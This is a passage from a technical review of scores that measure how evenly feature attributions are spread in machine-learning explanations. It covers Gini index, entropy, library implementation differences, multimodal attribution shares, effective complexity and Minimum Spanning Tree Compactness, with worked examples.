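Melis and colleagues keep only the top $m$ = 1,000 features from a space of more than a million. This cutoff can hide a long tail of small attributions. If 1,000 features share half the attribution equally and a million others share the rest equally, the full vector has a Gini index of about 0.50, but the top 1,000 alone have an index of 0, which means perfectly even.

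Their published figures for the Plankton app seem to imply a different $m$. Because $\mathcal{E}_2$ equals $1/(m \max_i p_i)$, the standard detector's largest share of 1.89% and $\mathcal{E}_2$ of 25.84% give $m \approx 205$. The weight-capped detector's figures give about 204. This could be the number of features with a nonzero attribution in that app. If so, padding the vector with zeros to 1,000 entries would lower the standard detector's $\mathcal{E}_2$ to 5.3% and its $\mathcal{E}_1$ from 60.7% to 12.4%. Readers can't tell from the score's name alone which version a paper used.

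### Color channels, resolution and tokens

A color image has three values per pixel, and most gradient-based methods return an attribution for each value. Suppose one pixel has attributions (3, −3, 0) and another has (1, 1, 1). Summing the absolute values within each pixel gives 6 and 3, with a Gini index of 0.17. Summing the signed values gives 0 and 3, with an index of 0.50, the maximum for two pixels.

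The sample code in the *Getting Started* guide for Quantus, another library for evaluating explanations, takes absolute values before summing the channels for saliency (the plain gradient), but sums signed values for Integrated Gradients. Xplique's defaults also differ by method. Most of its gradient-based methods average the channels, but saliency takes the maximum, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI, a service that tracks software packages. An evenness gap between saliency and Integrated Gradients could therefore come partly from how the software combined the color channels.

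Resolution matters for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps usually must be enlarged to match the image. Enlarging a 7 × 7 map to 224 × 224 by repeating each cell replaces each value with 1,024 copies. This cloning leaves the Gini index unchanged, but if the small map had an effective number of five cells, its normalized entropy would rise from 0.41 to 0.79.

Smooth interpolation also changes the Gini index, by an amount that depends on how the values are arranged. If the loan's absolute attributions are treated as a strip of pixels, (6, 2, 1, 1), inserting the midpoint between each pair of neighbors lowers the index from 0.40 to 0.38. If the same values are arranged as (6, 1, 2, 1), the index falls to 0.35.

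Language models raise a similar problem because they often split words into smaller pieces called tokens. Suppose four words have attributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and only the first is split, into three tokens with 2 each. The word-level Gini index is 0.40, but the token-level index is 0.13. Sarpong and Commey say that token and word attributions are not directly comparable unless the author states how one maps to the other. They consider the right unit for large language models an open question, with candidates ranging from parts of tokens to whole documents.

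### Changing the values but not their order

Squaring the loan's absolute attributions gives (36, 4, 1, 1). Income still comes first and savings second, but the Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.64. Taking square roots of the absolute attributions instead lowers the index to 0.20.

When a method's attributions add up to the change in the output, there is a good reason not to transform them. Squaring income's attribution of 6 points on the lender's scale gives 36, which is no longer a number of points. Grad-CAM values have no such unit, so it is harder to say that a map is meaningfully more concentrated than its square root.

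Subtracting a constant background also preserves the order, apart from ties. Subtracting 1 from the loan's absolute values gives (5, 1, 0, 0), with a Gini index of 0.67. In images, even a faint background can dominate the score because it covers so many pixels. Suppose 100 pixels of a 224 × 224 map have a value of 1 and the rest have 0.01. The background then holds 83% of the total, and the effective number of pixels based on entropy is about 27,900, compared with 100 without the background.

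In the blog post *Cleaning Up Complexity*, Tova A describes a map that looked sharp but received a higher complexity score from Quantus than one that looked noisy. Tova A traced the problem to a low, nearly constant background. Changing the overall scale made no meaningful difference, as expected for a score based on shares. The proposed fix subtracts a low percentile from each map and sets negative results to zero. It is based on a comparison of two maps, and the choice of percentile affects the score. The post gives the fifth percentile as an example, but its code defaults to the twentieth.

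Random error in the attributions can create a similar background. Methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling may give irrelevant features small positive or negative values, which would cancel in a signed sum but add up when we take absolute values. If the lender had 96 irrelevant features with an average absolute error of 0.05, the errors would make up 4.8/14.8, or 32%, of the total.

### When every attribution is zero

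An applicant identical to the average applicant has attributions of (0, 0, 0, 0) when the average is the baseline. Grad-CAM, which sets negative values to zero, also returns an all-zero map when no value is positive. In both cases each share is 0/0, so no evenness score has a natural value.

Software may still return a score for an all-zero vector. BEExAI gives a complexity of 0, the most concentrated value, and a Gini index of 1, above the maximum of 0.75 for a nonzero vector of four features. It returns these values because its code adds $10^{-8}$ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. PyTorch Geometric also adds a small constant to its denominator, but it computes the Gini index from differences between values, so it returns 0, the score for perfect evenness.

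The constant also distorts the score for vectors close to zero. If the loan's attributions shrink until their absolute values add up to $10^{-8}$, BEExAI's Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.52, although the shares have not changed. Gradients this small occur where a function is nearly flat. Sarpong and Commey's example of such flattening, $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, has a gradient of 0.034 at $x = 1$ and about $10^{-8}$ at $x = 4$.

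It is safest to leave out all-zero vectors and report how many there were. BEExAI includes them in an average over inputs, where they are hard to notice. One all-zero vector among ten raises the average Gini index from 0.40 to 0.46.

### What the libraries compute by default

Quantus, Xplique and BEExAI all compute the Gini index from absolute values and omit the correction for $1 - 1/d$. According to its documentation, Quantus first divides by the largest absolute value by default, which rescales the vector without changing the index. The table shows each function's result for the signed vector (6, 2, 1, −1), based on its code or documented formula.

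| Function | Treatment | Loan | With four zeros added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xplique, entropy | absolute values, no scaling | 1.089 | 1.089 |
| BEExAI, entropy | absolute values, divided by $d$ | 0.272 | 0.136 |
| xaitk-saliency, entropy | min-max scaling | 0.960 | 1.629 |
| Quantus, Xplique and BEExAI, Gini | absolute values, no correction | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| PyTorch Geometric, Gini | signed differences, corrected for $d$ | 0.733 | 0.886 |

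Adding the same four zeros leaves one entropy score unchanged, halves another and raises the third. PyTorch Geometric gives 0.733, higher than the corrected 0.533, because its code takes differences between signed values and uses absolute values only for the mean. The function is a penalty for training networks, so anyone who uses it to score attributions should take absolute values first.

All three evaluation libraries (Quantus, Xplique and BEExAI) treat a higher Gini index as better, and Xplique and BEExAI also treat lower entropy as better. Their rankings therefore assume that concentrated explanations are good, and someone testing the malware argument would have to reverse them.

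An early release of Quantus on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, came with a disclaimer about such differences. It says that the metrics' original authors had not verified the library's implementations, which may differ from theirs. It gives entropy as an example of a formula that may not measure what its name suggests.

### What a paper has to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies, which they present as a suggestion, not an agreed standard. The first three items are the model and the exact output, the features and any changes to their values, and the baseline. The next four cover how the method represents absent features, its path or sampling design, the mathematical properties it satisfies, and its approximation error and random seeds. The last three are a check that the attributions depend on the trained model or its data, measures of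 faithfulness and stability, and known weaknesses.

The second item is the most relevant to evenness. It covers what counts as a feature and whether the values are signed, absolute, normalized, clipped, smoothed, thresholded or aggregated. However, the checklist's sample reports are too brief for this purpose. For an image classifier, the entry under this item is "pixel-level attribution", without specifying how three color channels became one number per pixel. For a credit model, the entry lists the 14 columns but not how to treat negative values.

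To make an evenness score reproducible, a paper also needs to state:

- the formula, including the base of the logarithm, any correction for $d$ and any constant in the denominator
- the value of $d$, and whether it includes padding, borders and absent features
- how it handled negative values, and whether it did so before or after merging channels or tokens
- the resolution of the scored map and the method of enlarging it
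- the value of $m$, and any power, threshold or background subtraction
- the number of all-zero vectors and what happened to them
- the software version and every setting changed from its default

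## How is balance measured across groups of features and across many inputs?

A model's input may be a picture with thousands of pixels and a caption with a dozen words, but its developers often want to know only how much it relies on the picture and how much on the text. A lender may want to know which facts matter across all applicants, not just for one. Both questions require combining attributions, and combining them before scoring balance can give a different result from combining them after.

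### Adding up attributions within groups

Suppose the lender sorts the four features into money (income and savings) and track record (years in the job and missed payments). The applicant's attributions are (6, 2, 1, −1), so the absolute values add up to 8 for money and 2 for track record. The group shares are therefore (0.8, 0.2). Any evenness score can use these in place of feature shares. Their entropy is 0.500, or 72% of the maximum for two groups.

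Adding the signed attributions gives 8 and 0 instead, because the attributions for years in the job and the missed payment cancel out. The signed total is a group's net effect on the score, while the absolute total adds up the sizes of its features' individual effects.

An analyst can also form the groups first and compute one Shapley value for each group. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (2025) does this for models that answer questions about images. It masks whole objects instead of pixels and measures how much the model's written response changes. Opposing effects within an object cancel inside the model, so the attributions don't show them.

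With entropy, the group score and the feature score fit together exactly. Write $P_g$ for the share of group $g$, and $H_g$ for the entropy of the shares inside it after rescaling them to sum to 1. Then

$$H = -\sum_g P_g \ln P_g + \sum_g P_g H_g.$$

For the loan, this is 0.500 + 0.8 × 0.562 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 1.089, the entropy of the four original shares. The first term measures evenness between groups, and the other two measure evenness within them.

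When groups differ in size, attributions can't be even across both individual inputs and groups. Suppose an image has 100 patches and its caption has 10 words. If every patch and word has the same attribution, the image holds 91% of the total. If the image and caption each hold half, spread evenly within each, every word has ten times the attribution of a patch.

In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) report both versions for six models that answer multiple-choice questions about videos. The features are video frames, words in the question and words in the answer options. Modality Contribution is each group's share of the total absolute attribution. Per-Feature Contribution divides each group's total by its number of features and converts these averages to shares. The table gives results for two of the models on 50 questions from EgoSchema, a set of first-person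 videos.

| Model | Frames | Group totals (video, question, answers) | Group averages (video, question, answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20, 0.36, 0.44 | 0.51, 0.36, 0.13 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30, 0.14, 0.56 | 0.14, 0.40, 0.46 |

VideoLLaMA3 relies more on video than InternVideo does when measured by group totals, but far less when measured by group averages, because it spreads the video's contribution over 18 times as many frames. Totals are better for measuring how much a model depends on the video as a whole, and averages are better for checking whether a single frame matters as much as a single word.

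### The Feature Impact Balance score

Cadet, Ahmadi-Abhari and Haddadi (2022), in *FIB*, group features because their score, Feature Impact Balance, stops being informative when there are many. They designed the score for prediction errors instead of attributions. If a model predicts four numbers, errors of (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) have the same mean squared error, but in a medical record one badly wrong value may be much worse than four slightly wrong ones.

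The calculation converts the absolute errors for $M$ features into shares $c_1, \dots, c_M$, as for attributions. It then compares each share with the equal share $1/M$, adds up the squared differences, divides by the largest value that this sum can take, and subtracts the result from 1:

$$\mathrm{FIB} = 1 - \frac{M}{M-1} \sum_{k=1}^{M} \Big( c_k - \frac{1}{M} \Big)^2.$$

The errors (2, 0, 0, 0) score 0 and (1, 1, 1, 1) score 1. Because the shares sum to 1, the sum of squared differences equals $\sum c_k^2 - 1/M$, and substituting this turns the formula into the normalized Simpson index. The formula isn't specific to errors, so it also applies to attributions, and the loan shares again score 0.773. If there is no error, Cadet and colleagues set all the shares equal, so a perfect prediction scores 1.

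With many features, almost all scores are close to 1. If $n$ of the $M$ features share the error equally, the score is $\frac{M}{M-1}(1 - 1/n)$, so an error shared equally by only ten of 784 pixels scores 0.90. To spread the scores out, Cadet and colleagues combine the features into a few groups and compute the score across the groups.

The tests used autoencoders, which are networks trained to compress their input and then reproduce it, and variational autoencoders, which add randomness to the compressed version. The datasets were MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and SARCOS, which contains measurements from a robot arm with 21 features. Each reported value is an average over 100 trained networks.

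| Data and network | All features | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, autoencoder | 0.999 | 0.472 | 0.697 |
| MNIST, variational | 0.999 | 0.281 | 0.565 |
| SARCOS, autoencoder | 0.997 | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| SARCOS, variational | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.978 |

With two groups, the score is $4s(1-s)$, where $s$ is the larger group's share. A score of 0.472 means that half of the pixels had about 86% of the error, while 0.965 means that half of the SARCOS features had about 59%. The wide black borders of MNIST images probably explain much of the difference, since the borders are easy to reproduce.

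However, Cadet and colleagues formed these groups by sorting the errors and splitting the sorted list. This puts the largest errors together, so it gives the lowest score of any split into groups of that size. Sorting the loan shares produces groups with 0.8 and 0.2 of the total, which score 0.64, while the other two pairings both give 0.7 and 0.3, which score 0.84. If 784 errors are spaced evenly between 0 and 1, the sorted halves hold 75% and 25% of the total and score 0.75, but a random split scores close to 1. Sorting therefore accounts for part of the drop from 0.999 to 0.472. The drop does not show whether one region of the image has more error than another, because the groups do not correspond to regions.

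Groups chosen in advance avoid this problem. Cadet and colleagues suggest using them to compare kinds of input, but leave that for future work.

They also used the compressed representations from their autoencoders for other prediction tasks. On average, autoencoders that ranked in the top three on more tasks had higher balance scores. This result concerns evenly spread errors, so it isn't evidence that evenly spread attributions are useful.

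### How MM-SHAP divides credit between image and text

A model that takes several kinds of input, or modalities, such as images, text and sound, may still ignore one of them. For example, if "two" is the most common answer to "How many" questions about pictures in the training data, a model can often answer correctly without using the picture.

A common test of how much a model uses a picture is to remove the picture and measure how far accuracy falls. Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, object that a model may use the picture and still answer wrongly, in which case removing the picture can't lower its accuracy. The test also fails when the task is to judge whether a caption matches a picture. A model that correctly rejects a mismatched caption will probably reject it without the picture too, so its accuracy stays the same even if it used the picture.

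MM-SHAP instead estimates a Shapley value for every text token and image patch. To represent absence, it replaces a token with a mask symbol and sets the pixels of a patch to zero. Write $\Phi_T$ for the sum of the absolute Shapley values of the text tokens and $\Phi_I$ for the sum over the image patches. The text share is

$$\text{T-SHAP} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I},$$

and the image share, V-SHAP, is the remainder. Averaging over many image-text pairs gives a score for a dataset.

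An image paired with a longer text is split into more, smaller patches, and most images end up with 16. This keeps the text and image groups about the same size, so a text share of 50% means that attribution is balanced both between the groups and per feature.

The image share still depends on how finely MM-SHAP divides the image into patches. Suppose the left half of a patch raises the output by 3 and the right half lowers it by 2, with no interaction between them. As one patch, they add |3 − 2| = 1 to the image's total contribution, but as two patches they add 3 + 2 = 5. Smaller patches can therefore raise the image share even when the model stays the same.

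Parcalabescu and Frank applied MM-SHAP to six models. The table shows each model's text share for matching captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and its average text share over VALSE, a benchmark that tests whether models notice when one detail in a caption is wrong.

| Model | Text share, MSCOCO | Text share, VALSE |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| LXMERT | 35.5% | 41.9% |
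| ALBEF (four versions) | 56.6–64.1% | 56.0–62.4% |

Parcalabescu and Frank attribute CLIP's balance to its design, which processes image and text in separate networks and compares them only at the end. Some of the other models rely more on images and others more on text, whereas in earlier studies every tested model favored the same modality.

A model's balance can also change with the input. LXMERT's text share rose from 35.5% for matching captions to 62.8% for captions unrelated to the picture.

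The text share had almost no correlation with accuracy. LXMERT's accuracy was 42.6% on a counting test designed to expose a preference for small numbers and 69.2% on one where that preference would help, but its text share was nearly the same on both, at 46.4% and 47.3% respectively. This supports the claim that MM-SHAP measures something other than performance. It also means that a model with a balanced score may still misinterpret one or both modalities.

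### Modality shares in newer models

Newer models generate their answers one token at a time, so each input feature has a separate Shapley value for each output token. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) rescales the values for each output token, averages the signed results over the whole answer, and then takes absolute values. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (Cappellazzo, Petridis and Pantic, 2026) takes absolute values first and then adds them up over all output tokens.

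Averaging attributions before taking absolute values can give a very different image share from taking absolute values first. Suppose a prompt has one word and one image patch, and the answer has two tokens. The word's values for those tokens are 0.6 and −0.6, and the patch's are 0.4 and 0.4. Averaging the signed values leaves the word with 0, so the image share is 100%. Taking absolute values first gives totals of 1.2 for the word and 0.8 for the patch, so the image share is 40%.

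Parcalabescu and Frank found that all four of the models they tested, each with 7 billion parameters, relied much more on text than on images. The image contributed more when a model explained its answer than when it gave the answer. These models receive longer prompts than the earlier models, so most images had 36 patches instead of 16, which makes comparisons between them less direct.

Cappellazzo and colleagues studied six speech recognition models that use both sound and video of the speaker's lips. All six shifted toward the video as background noise increased, but sound still had 38% to 46% of the attribution when the noise was ten times as powerful as the speech. Cappellazzo and colleagues call this a persistent bias toward audio. But an absolute Shapley value includes any influence on the output, so noise that disturbs a prediction adds to the audio share just as speech does.

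The balance in Pollard and Wray's video models also depended on the test format. As they added wrong answer options, the average contribution of the answer words fell, and those of the frames and question words rose. The newest of the six models dates from 2025, so the results may not apply to larger systems released since.

An equal split may not be the best one. *BalanceBenchmark* (2025) varied the settings of methods that balance modalities during training and compared a Shapley-based measure of imbalance with performance. In its examples, the most balanced setting performed worse than a moderately balanced one, and sometimes worse than a baseline trained without these methods.

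*Beyond Forced Modality Balance* (2026) reports a similar result for a training method that sets a target for each modality based on how informative it is. Replacing these with equal targets lowered accuracy on three datasets, from 76.04% to 75.20%, from 86.45% to 85.10% and from 78.23% to 77.10%. Parcalabescu and Frank likewise do not assume that a model should rely equally on its modalities.

### The mean of the scores or the score of the mean

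Suppose a model returns the larger of two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and $x_1$ is larger for half of the inputs. Gradient times input gives (4, 0) for the input (4, 1) and (0, 4) for the input (1, 4). By this attribution, the model uses only $x_1$ for half of its inputs and only $x_2$ for the rest.

This model's score depends on whether we average before or after computing normalized entropy. If we score each input separately, every normalized entropy is 0, so the mean score is 0, which indicates perfectly concentrated attributions. Averaging the attributions first gives (2, 2), which has a normalized entropy of 1 and indicates a perfectly even spread.

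Both calculations are valid. The mean of the scores describes a typical decision, while the score of the mean describes the model's reliance on its features over the whole dataset. The malware argument concerns typical decisions, because an attacker has to disguise one app at a time and changing a single feature might be enough. A lender deciding which facts to collect needs the score of the mean, which shows that both features are necessary.

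For shares averaged across inputs, the entropy of the mean is never lower than the mean of the entropies, because entropy is concave. The difference, called the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 only if every input has the same shares. In the example it is $\ln 2$, the maximum for two features. Reporting both entropies shows how much the important features change from one input to another.

Modality shares have the same ambiguity. An average text share of 50% could come from a model that always uses both modalities equally or from one that uses only text on half of the inputs and only images on the rest. The second model's text shares would have a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Parcalabescu and Frank report a standard deviation of about 12 points across their experiments, which suggests that CLIP was fairly balanced on individual inputs too.

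Signed attributions can cancel when averaged across inputs. In the loan model with the average applicant as the baseline, each attribution is a weight multiplied by the applicant's difference from the average. These differences sum to 0 across all applicants, so every feature has a mean attribution of 0. Taking absolute values before averaging prevents this, but inputs with large attributions can still dominate. The vectors (100, 0) and (0, 1) average to (50, 0.5), which gives the first feature 99% of the total, while converting each vector to shares before averaging gives each feature half.

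To make explanations more stable, Bhatt and colleagues average signed Shapley values over an input's nearest neighbors, giving closer neighbors more weight. Because signed values can cancel, this averaging can raise or lower the entropy. Mean entropy fell from 1.36 to 1.24 on Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, and rose from 2.33 to 2.61 on hospital records.

### Global feature importance spread

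The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a score called global feature importance spread. The score is the entropy of feature importances for the whole model, so it belongs with the scores of the mean. According to the entry, low entropy is a sign that a model is easier to explain. The entry includes a disclaimer that the OECD has not vetted or endorsed the metric.

By this standard, a model that returns the larger of two features would be as hard to explain as possible, because both features are equally important overall. Yet a reader would need only one feature to understand each decision.

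*Evaluating explainability for machine learning predictions using model-agnostic metrics* (Munoz, da Costa and colleagues, 2023) gives two formulas for the spread. The first, the entropy ratio, is the normalized entropy. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence from equal shares, is the Theil index, which for $d$ features is $\ln d$ minus the entropy. This divergence cannot exceed $\ln d$, although the paper gives its range as extending to infinity.

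They calculated both for three models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. One set of importances came from permutation, which shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the model's error grows. The other came from a surrogate, a small decision tree trained to imitate the model.

| Model | Entropy ratio, permutation | Entropy ratio, surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.723 | 0.241 |
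| Random forest | 0.716 | 0.246 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.493 | 0.286 |

Gradient boosting is the most concentrated of the three by permutation but the least by surrogate. The surrogate's scores are low partly because Munoz and colleagues limit the tree to a depth of three, so it can make at most seven splits and use at most seven features.

The published scores can also be used to estimate the number of model inputs, $d$. Since the two formulas share the same entropy, dividing the divergence by 1 minus the entropy ratio gives $\ln d$. For gradient boosting, this is 2.324/0.507 = 4.58, so $d$ is about 98. The dataset has only 14 features, but several are categorical, such as occupation, so each category probably had its own column. Adding up the attributions for the columns that belong to each original feature would give a score over the 14 features a person would recognize.

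Munoz and colleagues also propose two stability scores that measure whether importances vary across the data. One computes the entropy ratio for each input and then measures how even those ratios are. The other does the same for each feature, using its importance across inputs. Both can miss a change in which feature matters most. If half the inputs have shares of (0.9, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.9), the most important feature switches, but all inputs have the same entropy ratio and the two features' ratios equal each other. Both scores are therefore 1, which indicates perfect stability.

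### Combining several attribution methods

Averaging across methods can have the same effect as averaging across inputs. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, one method gives the attributions (−1, 0) for an input and another gives (0, 1). Each has an entropy of 0, but their average, (−0.5, 0.5), has the maximum entropy of $\ln 2$. Both features appear equally important in the average, although each method gave weight to only one.

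Averaging explanations is still useful because an analyst usually doesn't know which method is best. Bhatt and colleagues prove that the average is no farther from an ideal explanation than the individual methods are on average, although the best single method may be closer.

Two proposed procedures combine explanations without raising the entropy above that of the simplest explanation. Both start by scaling every explanation to the same length, so that a method with large values does not dominate.

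The first procedure resembles gradient descent. It moves from each explanation towards the average, and also from the average towards each explanation. Each step changes one feature by a small amount, and each path continues only while the entropy falls. The procedure returns the lowest-entropy point reached on any path.

The second procedure shrinks the region between the explanations. For every pair of explanations $g_1$ and $g_2$, it searches for the mixture $w g_1 + (1 - w) g_2$, with $w$ between 0 and 1, that has the lowest entropy. The lowest-entropy mixtures from all pairs become the new candidates, and the search repeats for a fixed number of rounds.

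Bhatt and colleagues show the result for one image of a handwritten 4. The best single method had an entropy of 3.688, equivalent to about 40 equally important pixels. The first procedure lowered it to 3.575, or 36 pixels, and the second to 3.208, or 25 pixels.

The second procedure can improve on the best single explanation only when methods disagree about a feature's sign. If two explanations have the same signs, each feature's share in a mixture lies between its shares in the two originals. Because entropy is concave, one of the originals then has the lowest entropy. If the explanations give a feature opposite signs, a mixture can cancel it entirely. For example, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.6, −0.4) average to (0.6, 0), which has an entropy of 0. The second feature is missing from this combined explanation, even though both methods gave it 40% of the attribution.

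## What do measures that consult the model or the image layout add?

Randomly shuffling an image's attributions among its pixels would turn the heat map into noise but leave the entropy and the Gini index unchanged. Effective complexity and Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness would usually change. The first is computed by running the model to test whether the top-ranked features are enough to determine its output, and the second depends on where the top pixels lie in the image.

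### Effective complexity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, define effective complexity through four steps:

1. Rank the features by absolute attribution.
2. Hold the top $k$ features at their actual values and treat the rest as unknown.
3. Estimate the expected loss, for instance by drawing many values for the unknown features, running the model on each draw and averaging the loss between the new outputs and the original one.
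4. Find the smallest $k$ for which the expected loss is below a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Write $S_k$ for the top $k$ features, $x_{S_k}$ for their actual values, $X_{\text{rest}}$ for the random values of the others and $\ell$ for the loss. Then

$$k^* = \min \Big\{ k : \mathbb{E}\big[ \ell\big( f(x), \, f(x_{S_k}, X_{\text{rest}}) \big) \big] < \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

For the loan, suppose each unknown feature has two equally likely values: an income of 40 or 60, savings of 0 or 4, four or six years in the job, and zero or one missed payment. The loss is the squared difference from the applicant's score of 8. Income has the largest attribution, followed by savings. Years in the job and missed payments tie, and missed payments are ranked higher in the table.

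| Features kept | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Income | 1.54 |
| Income, savings | 0.54 |
| Income, savings, missed payments | 0.04 |
| All four | 0 |

The effective complexity is 2 at a tolerance of 1 and 3 at a tolerance of 0.1. If the tie were broken in favor of years in the job instead, keeping three features would leave an error of 0.50, and the effective complexity at a tolerance of 0.1 would be 4.

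Effective complexity also depends on the choice of loss. If the lender only cares whether the decision changes, income alone is enough, because an applicant with an income of 60 scores at least 6 + 0 + 0.8 − 1 = 5.8 and always gets the loan. The effective complexity is then 1 at any tolerance, although the entropy-based effective number of features is 2.97.

Effective complexity uses the attributions only to rank features, so squaring them doesn't change its value. Subhash and colleagues contrast this all-or-nothing treatment of features with entropy, which accounts for the size of each attribution. But a bad ranking raises effective complexity. If a method ranked income last, keeping the other three features would leave an error of 2, and the effective complexity at a tolerance of 1 would be 4 instead of 2. A low value therefore requires both a model whose output depends mainly on a few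 features and a method that ranks those features first.

The measure also accounts for interactions, because the unknown features all vary at the same time. Suppose an alarm sounds when either of two sensors is on, and both are on. Switching off either sensor alone has no effect, so a test that changes one feature at a time would score both as irrelevant. If both are unknown and equally likely to be on or off, the alarm stays silent a quarter of the time.

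Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez allow analysts to draw the unknown values either independently of the known ones or conditionally on them. If high earners usually have savings, knowing an applicant's income narrows down the likely savings, so the conditional version may need fewer features.

Keeping more features doesn't always reduce the error. When the lender knows only income and years in the job, the expected error is 1.50. Adding missed payments raises it to 2, because the errors from missed payments and savings had partly canceled. Software therefore can't safely skip values of $k$, and an image with 50,000 pixels could need 50,000 estimates, each requiring many runs of the model.

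### Tests on a formula and a news excerpt

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez first used a function with a known formula,

$$f(x) = \tfrac{2}{3} e^{x_0 + x_1} - x_3 \sin(x_2) + x_2,$$

which has six inputs between 0 and 1, although $x_4$ and $x_5$ have no effect. They compared four sets of attributions at one point.

| Method | Nonzero attributions | Effective complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 3 |
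| Gradient times input | 4 | 3 |
| Integrated Gradients | 4 | 4 |
| Random attributions | 6 | 6 |

At that point $x_3$ is 0.99, so the last two terms of the formula nearly cancel, whatever the value of $x_2$. The gradient and gradient times input both rank $x_2$ last among the four active inputs. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives attributions of about (0.23, 0.47, 0.30, −0.27) and ranks $x_0$ last. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, leaving $x_2$ unknown gives an expected squared error of about 0.002, compared with 0.51 for $x_0$. Any tolerance from 0.003 to 0.1 reproduces the published values for these three methods.

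Entropy gives effective numbers of 3.2, 3.4 and 3.9 for the same three methods, so here it agrees with effective complexity, but for a different reason: Integrated Gradients spreads its attributions more evenly.

The other test used one 25-word news excerpt, about men accused of plotting a coup in Equatorial Guinea, and a network that sorts news by topic. Every word had a nonzero attribution under all three methods, but the effective complexity was 17 for the gradient, 13 for gradient times input and 6 for Integrated Gradients. As a check, each method's top words were kept and the rest were replaced with random words. The network still chose the original topic for 77%, 75% and 76% of the altered texts, respectively.

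Six words from Integrated Gradients preserved the topic about as often as 17 from the gradient. The six included "coup", "equatorial" and "guinea", none of which were among the gradient's 17, so very different sets of words can be enough for the same prediction. However, the check covers only one excerpt, and its result follows largely from the definition of effective complexity, which selects words that keep the prediction stable when the others vary.

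Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez suggest using their metrics to choose a few explanations to show participants in user studies, which would make such studies cheaper. They do not offer the metrics as a replacement for user studies.

### The function called Effective Complexity in Quantus

A simpler measure counts the absolute attributions above a threshold, without running the model. In the loan example, all four exceed 0.5 and two exceed 1.5. With a threshold of zero, the measure gives the number of nonzero attributions, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez list as a separate measure called complexity. In the news test, that number was 25 for all three methods, so it could not distinguish them.

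Quantus uses the name Effective Complexity for the threshold count. Its package page, *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*, cites Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez but describes the metric as the number of attributions whose absolute value exceeds a threshold. The `eps` setting is therefore a cutoff for attributions, while $\varepsilon$ in the original definition is a tolerance for the model's loss.

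When the cutoff is low, the measure counts almost every pixel. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* applies a cutoff of 0.00001 to 20 gradient maps. The count is 50,176 for 19 of them and 50,175 for the other. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so the count is at or just below its maximum for every map and can't distinguish between them.

### How Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness works

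Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, argue that a heat map is more legible when its most important pixels cover a small area and form a few cohesive clusters. Their score, Minimum Spanning Tree Compactness (MST-C), measures both properties:

1. Take absolute attributions and keep the pixels above the 80th percentile. In a 224 × 224 image, this leaves about 10,035 pixels.
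2. Build a graph by linking each of these pixels to its 500 nearest neighbors among them. The length of a link is the distance between the two pixels.
3. Find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that still connects every pixel. Call its length $L$.
4. Divide the number of pixels $n$ by $L$ to get cohesion.
5. Draw the convex hull, the outline that a rubber band would form around the pixels, and call its area $A$. The spread score is $1/\sqrt{A}$, which is higher for a smaller area.
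6. Multiply the two, and scale the result by the length of the image's diagonal, $D$:

$$\text{MST-C} = D \cdot \frac{n}{L} \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{A}}.$$

The three arrangements below show the effect of position in a 10 × 10 image where four pixels have equal attributions and all others have none. Every evenness score is the same for all three arrangements. The last column leaves out the scaling by $D$.

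| Arrangement | $L$ | $\sqrt{A}$ | Cohesion × spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 2 × 2 block | 3 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Two adjacent pairs on opposite sides | 11 | 3 | 0.121 |
| One pixel in each corner | 27 | 9 | 0.016 |

The hull is sensitive to outliers. Suppose the top fifth of the pixels in a 224 × 224 map form a solid 100 × 100 square in the middle. Moving four of those pixels to the corners of the image stretches the hull over the whole image and cuts the score by more than half. Elongating the shape, however, hardly changes the score. A strip 45 pixels high and 223 wide contains about as many pixels as the square and scores almost the same. A straight line of pixels has a hull with no area, so Mesgari and colleagues set $\sqrt{A}$ to the length of the image's diagonal, which gives the line the lowest possible spread score.

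Each pixel needs links to many neighbors because the tree can only use links in the graph. Scores stabilize at about five neighbors per pixel, but Mesgari and colleagues use 500 because every graph in their tests was connected at that setting. Scoring then takes about 2.5 seconds per iteration. Two large solid blobs could still be unconnected if they were far enough apart, since each pixel's 500 nearest neighbors would lie in its own blob.

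### Scores for six methods and three networks

Mesgari and colleagues scored attributions for 250 images from PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of everyday scenes with 20 kinds of object. They used three networks. ResNet34 and VGG-16 were trained to classify images, while SimCLR was trained to represent images without labels. The attribution methods included three sets of LRP rules and GradientSHAP, which approximates Shapley values. The table gives the average scores, where higher means more compact.

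| Method | ResNet34 | VGG-16 | SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265.0 | 197.8 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 116.0 | 118.2 | 119.2 |
| GradientSHAP | 116.3 | 118.0 | 122.0 |
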